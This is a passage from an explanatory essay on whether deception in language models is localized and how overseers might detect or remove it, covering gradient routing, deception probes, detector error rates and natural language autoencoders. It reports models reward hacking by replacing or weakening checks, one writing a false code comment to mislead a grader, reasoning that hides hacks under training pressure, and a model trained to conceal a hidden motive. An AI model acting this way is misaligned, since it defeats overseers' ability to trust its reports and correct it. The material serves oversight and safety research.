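*Gradient Routing*, by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), introduced a way to use such labels, and gave the capacity for deception as one example of what developers might want to control. In ordinary training, each example *x* produces a gradient *gᵢ* for every weight *wᵢ*, which indicates how changing that weight would affect the model's error. Training then adjusts all the weights. Gradient routing decides which weights each example may adjust. In its simplest form, the update is

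*wᵢ* ← *wᵢ* − *η mᵢ*(*x*) *gᵢ*(*x*),

where *η* sets the size of the step and *mᵢ*(*x*) is 1 if the example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. Developers reserve a region of the network for the unwanted ability and set its weights to zero after training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used the following rules in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

| Training example | Reserved region | Rest of the model |
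|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Learns | Active but does not learn |
| Unlabelled | Learns | Learns |
| Labelled as harmless | Switched off | Learns |

If every unwanted example were labelled, developers could leave those examples out of training. Routing is meant to help when some labels are missing, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved region. These features then become active on similar unlabelled examples and reduce the model's error, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. For example, if the region reduces an error from 10 to 2, and the gradient is proportional to the error, the gradient on the other weights is only a fifth as large.

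In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, but that entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model learns from unlabelled text outside the region reserved for it. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, reserved a region for Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the region, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the learning from unlabelled text had leaked outside the region. In models from 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less.

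They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of further training on the subject, compared with 13 million when a standard method had removed it after training.

Roland and colleagues scaled a version of routing to 5 billion parameters. Each layer had a small removable block of neurons for each of four specialised subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. In an 800-million-parameter model, they left half of the training data unlabelled. With the blocks removed, the model predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. A model trained without the labelled examples did about as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training. They warn that a clean separation may be impossible when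 an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### A test on cheating

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a behavior closer to deception, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. They added two sets of new neurons to a finished model, one to keep and one to discard. Responses that a monitor flagged as cheating updated only the discard set, while other responses updated both.

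In their main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return the code that checked its answer. It could cheat by substituting a check that always passed, which the monitor detected, or by deleting the rule that each number be used only once, which the monitor missed. When the researchers penalised flagged responses, the model stopped substituting the check but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. With routing, it substituted the check in up to 38% of attempts during training. Once the researchers removed the discard set, the model hardly cheated, and the share of problems it solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

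This result is weak evidence about where in the model undetected cheating would be located, because the model never learned any. It was already earning the reward by cheating in the detectable way, so learning another way would have added little reward. Ward and colleagues recognise this, and their other experiments are better tests. In some of their simpler tasks, for example, models cheated in undetected ways throughout training, and removing the discard set still greatly reduced this cheating.

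They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, but the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. After they removed the discard set, the model never cheated on 99 new tasks, even though they told it to. The original model cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model trained in the same way without routing cheated on about 80%. This shows that routing can remove far more than what the model learned from the labelled examples, although the researchers trained only one model with each method. They also chose the labelled examples at random, so the unlabelled ones involved the same kinds of cheating, whereas a real monitor would tend to miss the subtler kinds.

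Models trained with routing sometimes learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty, possibly because the discard set had absorbed useful skills along with the cheating.

### Whether deception would stay where developers put it

Developers who route deception must first recognise some of it. As in tests of lie detectors, the labels would mostly cover deception that is already easy to expose. Ward and colleagues address part of this problem well. Their monitor affects only which weights are updated on a response and does not change the reward, so training doesn't favour deception that the monitor misses. But undetected deception can still earn a reward, and training can then reinforce it in the weights that developers keep.

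The designers' other answer is absorption, which depends on the unlabelled deception resembling the labelled kind. Unlabelled Spanish is easy to absorb because it shares its words and grammar with labelled Spanish, but a lie about a gearbox and a misleading silence about a medical result may have little in common. Luikham found that the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception overlap only partly, although Merrill and Srivastava's attention heads affected deception in several situations. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and say that routing can fail if what the discard set learns from detected cheating does not carry over to undetected cheating.

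The difference could be large. If a model sees 10,000 unlabelled deceptive examples and 1% of the learning reaches the remaining weights, as with Spanish, those weights learn as much as they would from 100 examples. If half of it does, they learn as much as they would from 5,000.

Even with perfect absorption, a model might learn to deceive again after the removal. A model that has lost its knowledge of biology has to relearn many facts, but a model that has lost only its tendency to deceive would still know the truth and be able to predict what listeners will believe. It might need only a little further training to combine these abilities again, and unless developers routed that training too, the new deception might not form in a known place.

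A direct test would route only outright lies to one region of the model and leave omissions and misleading truths unlabelled. If removing that region stopped the lies but not the other forms of deception, developers would have localized only lying. They should also check whether removing it damages skills the model uses for honest tasks.

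## What each answer implies for oversight

If a dedicated part of a model produced deception, an overseer could remove that part. If deception were a direction in the model's activations, the overseer could monitor that direction. If neither were true, the overseer would have to judge the model's conduct, written reasoning and internal state as a whole. Each approach can fail, and some failures are much harder to notice than others.

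### If deception had its own part

An overseer who deleted a part dedicated to deception could give regulators and customers a reason to believe that the model cannot deceive, which no other method is expected to provide. The overseer could also check each new version of the model for the same part, unless further training had moved it.

To justify such a certificate, the overseer would have to show that removing the part stops every kind of deception, even in situations that weren't used to find it, and that no other part of the model could take over its role.

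Behavioural tests alone can't support a strong certificate that a model doesn't deceive. If a model deceives at a rate *p* in some kind of situation, the chance that it passes *n* tests of that kind without deceiving is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is above roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, an overseer could rule out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but that would still allow 1,000 deceptions per million responses. Ruling out more than 100 per million would take about 30,000 clean tests, and the result would apply only to situations like the ones tested.

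Knowing the mechanism could extend the conclusion to situations that haven't been tested. A mechanic who has removed a car's engine doesn't need to test the car on every road, because nothing else in it can turn the wheels. An overseer would similarly need to know that nothing else in the network can produce the deception. The evidence so far is mostly about a few attention heads that affect instructed lying, which is far from enough to show this.

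If the removal failed, the overseer might not find out for a long time. Like the rats that managed without a motor cortex until the obstacles gave way, an edited model could pass every standard test and then deceive someone in a situation the tests didn't cover. This would be worse if people had dropped their other checks because of the certificate. Damage to legitimate skills would be easier to spot, because customers would complain if the model could no longer write a convincing villain or keep a surprise party secret.

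### If deception were a direction

If the model used a direction across thousands of neurons, the overseer would have no small part to remove, but monitoring the direction would take very little computation. Reading one direction in the residual stream of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes 8,192 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model's own computation. The overseer could check every token of every conversation and send suspicious responses to a person. The overseer could also subtract the direction only when its strength is high, which would spare most honest responses the side effects of steering.

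Goodfire has built monitors of this kind for reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, reward hacked in 50% to 96% of attempts on three common tests for AI agents. The examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so much of this behaviour is milder than fraud.

The researchers found a direction by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. They searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps. These passages suggest the direction represents something broader than a style of programming,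 even though it came from code. Probes for the signal also caught reward hacks that a language model reading the agents' reasoning had missed.

Goodfire's signal is more promising than the features labelled "deception" that stayed inactive while models lied about being the Slugmaster, because it accompanied real misconduct. But it may still respond partly to the topic of cheating. A useful control would be an honest agent whose job is to find loopholes in a test. That agent would constantly reason about cheating without cheating, and a monitor that flagged it would be hard to use.

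Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause a training run during a hack, or to find broken tasks that encourage hacking so that developers can fix them. An imperfect detector suits these uses because hacking is so common. A detector with the Apollo probe's corrected figures on role-playing would catch 73.2% of bad responses and flag 1% of good ones. If half of all responses were bad, nearly 99% of those it flagged would be bad.

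The same detector would be far less useful against rare deception. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, it would catch about 73 of them and also flag 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, or 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 10,070 flagged responses would be deceptive, and a person spending five minutes on each would need about 840 hours to read them all.

A second detector that examines only the flagged responses could greatly reduce the work. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first one's. It would then flag 73.2% of the 73 deceptive responses, or about 54, and 1% of the 9,999 honest ones, or about 100. A person could read those 154 responses in 13 hours, and about a third would be deceptive. However, the second detector would miss about 19 deceptive responses that the first one caught. The table shows what happens if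 the second detector repeats more of the first one's false alarms but still flags 54 deceptive responses.

| Share of false alarms that the second detector repeats | Honest responses still flagged | Share of flagged responses that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 35% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1% |

Two detectors' false alarms are probably not independent. The honest responses that one detector wrongly flags may involve fiction, conflicts of interest or awkward admissions, any of which could trigger the other detector too. Two probes trained on similar examples would probably share many errors. A probe and a language model that reads the text should share fewer, but both might flag an honest response because its subject seems suspicious.

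An overseer can measure how often two detectors raise the same false alarms by running both on responses known to be honest. Measuring how often they miss the same deceptions is much harder, because it requires deceptive responses that someone has already exposed.

When overseers detect deception by monitoring a direction in the model's activations, the obvious failure is too many false alarms, after which reviewers may stop reading carefully. Missing real deception is more dangerous. If a new kind of deception barely affects the direction, or further training changes how the model represents deception, there may be fewer alarms and the model will appear to have improved. Overseers could regularly insert known examples of deception to check that the monitor still catches them, but this would only test for kinds they already know about.

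### If deception had neither

A used-car sales program might hide a faulty gearbox using the same predictions and calculations it uses to answer honestly. To catch this, an overseer would have to compare the information the program had with what it told buyers, and check whether any discrepancy served its goal.

Some oversight needs no access to the model's internals. If an agent reports that its software passed every test but the log records three failures, the report is false whatever went on inside the agent. Amodei considers external behaviour unreliable evidence of deceit, and compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. That is a good objection to questioning a model, but a weaker one to checking its claims against records it can't alter. Such checks work only where the overseer can establish the facts, and they would miss statements that are true but misleading.

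The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that almost anything people want from interpretability is probably easier to get without it, especially when the aim is to counter deception. The AuditBench results give this some support, since the three most successful tools used only what the audited model wrote.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal a plan to deceive. But Brodsky (2026) reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when that reasoning is the main clue to bad behaviour. Training can also make the reasoning less revealing. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google's researchers looked back at a small training run, not part of any released model, that had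 put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

The model's reasoning omitted 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

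If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end. Hacks mentioned in the model's reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, and unmentioned hacks would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see a modest drop in hacks, even though the hidden ones had quadrupled. Training a model against a detector can make the detector uninformative, whether it is based on the model's words or its activations.

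### Putting an internal state into words

An overseer who doesn't know which parts or directions matter could try to read the whole internal state. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, attempt this by translating activations into English and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

1. Record the activations *h* at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale them to length 1.
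2. Insert *h* into the input of a copy of the model, called the verbalizer, in the place where a word would go. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs describing *h*.
3. Give only this description to the reconstructor, another copy of the model that ends at the layer *h* came from. It produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activations.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns directly from the error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning more reward for descriptions that lead to better estimates.

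The researchers measure success with the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average of all the activations. Guessing *h̄* every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation is missing from the reconstructions. A sign of deception could be in the missing part. If it accounted for a thousandth of the variation, leaving it out of every description would lower the score by only about 0.001, and training would have little reason to include it.

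This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked whether the copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points, or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

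In one case from the audit, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave the misreported answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Another interpretability method supported the finding that Claude had calculated the answer in advance. A simple alarm for deception could have fired here without revealing that Claude already had an answer or whether it had planned to deceive.

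A more worrying case came from the training of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written output did not explain this. The descriptions of its activations referred to someone grading the work and described the line as a way to mislead them. If the descriptions are right, the autoencoder revealed the main elements of deception together: the fact being hidden, the person being misled and what the model stood to gain.

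Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions changed when one of Claude's beliefs, its suspicion that it was being tested, should have changed. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted Claude as suspicious if any description indicated suspicion. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It happened in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced suspicion. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured suspicion or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it.

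These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something like suspicion, but they don't show how strong that suspicion is. The method can also miss suspicion. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less suspicion than Claude openly expressed.

### An audit with and without translations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes.

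An AI investigator with the new autoencoder could discover the underlying motive without access to the model's training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders did not help. The new autoencoder mainly helped the investigator connect odd behaviour to its cause, and the investigator did not find significantly more biases with it.

Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, while those from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. An overseer can use this method without knowing which components carry a goal, but may miss the goal by reading from the wrong layer.

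The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so it has learned from the same documents about the Oxford study. It might recall the study from its training instead of reading about it in the activations. The source hardly matters in an audit, where the investigator just wants to find the secret, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the motive influenced a particular answer.

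The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean history, one description mentioned a chronicle that was not in the text. The descriptions were right about the general subject more often than the details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. These patterns come from claims people could check against the text, and may not hold for claims about what the model was thinking. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description.

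Some processing may be impossible to put into words. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. If the verbalizer has a similar limit, it could leave out a deceptive habit that works automatically.

The method is also hard to apply to long transcripts. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need five million tokens of description. Overseers could use a probe that takes little compute to choose which passages to translate, but the two checks would not be independent, since both rely on the same model's activations. The verbalizer's errors might also be very persuasive. If it produced an innocent explanation for a deceptive answer by guesswork, the overseer would read a fluent but false account of the model's thoughts.

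### How much to expect from interpretability

In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in models by 2027. He argued that researchers had recently learned to identify millions of concepts inside models and trace some of the steps between them, and that even partial progress would help. He acknowledged that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model but thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The 2027 target looks very ambitious, because it is only weeks away and lie detectors still miss most lies at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

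Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the next month in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. A model takes up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases where the danger often lies. They also list methods that disappointed after early excitement, such as saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. In a 2020 test, the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.

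Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against explaining a whole model but weaker against finding one property, because a complex system can still have a simple part. The brain is at least as complex as the weather, yet Ferrier could predict which limb a lesion would paralyse. They also point out that models often keep their overall behaviour after losing entire layers, which they take as a reason to study patterns across many neurons instead of individual components. But test scores can fail to reflect this kind of damage, so the missing layers may have mattered more than they seemed to.

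They recommend representation engineering, which finds such patterns and strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, which includes the kind of steering that works well on some models and poorly on others. It would be most useful for oversight if deception is low-dimensional. They note that a real MRI measures blood flow rather than single neurons, so Amodei's MRI analogy may fit their approach better than his. But MRI has done badly at detecting lies, so the analogy is less encouraging than either side suggests.

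A third view is that no current approach, including interpretability, will be highly reliable for systems far more capable than people. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) recommends treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Behavioural tests have serious flaws too, but Nanda thinks people who argue that only interpretability can detect deception have held these tests to an unfairly strict standard. In extracts quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer expects interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

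The case for several layers of checks depends on how much their failures overlap. Three checks that each miss a tenth of deceptions would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were independent, but a tenth if they all missed the same ones. Nanda's proposal is therefore most convincing when the checks use different kinds of evidence, such as activations, records of what the model did and tests that tempt it to misbehave.

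Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted this outlook as research policy in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks with measurable results. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's reasoning, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

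Critics think this policy could discourage the most important discoveries. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers measure both understanding and performance, they end up prioritising performance and keep methods because they score well rather than because they explain anything. The pragmatic policy still seems better for someone who must decide next month whether to release a model. But a measurable task about deception has to use deceptions people already know how to recognise, and a deeper understanding of models might be the only way to find others.

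In 2026, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits, although its chief executive had hoped for a precise scan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer in these autoencoders as a black box that gives no account of the model's mechanism. Cammarata, by contrast, that year abandoned his belief that most neurons are too tangled to read. Neither change shows whether a model has a part or direction for deception.

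Overseers may also have to persuade other people. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that anyone could convince others that a model is deceptive without behavioural evidence. A company pressed to withdraw a profitable model would have reason to dispute a probe's score or a translated thought, much as judges doubted the brain scans that Cephos sold. An internal signal would be more persuasive if it led investigators to a false report or a hidden action that anyone could check.
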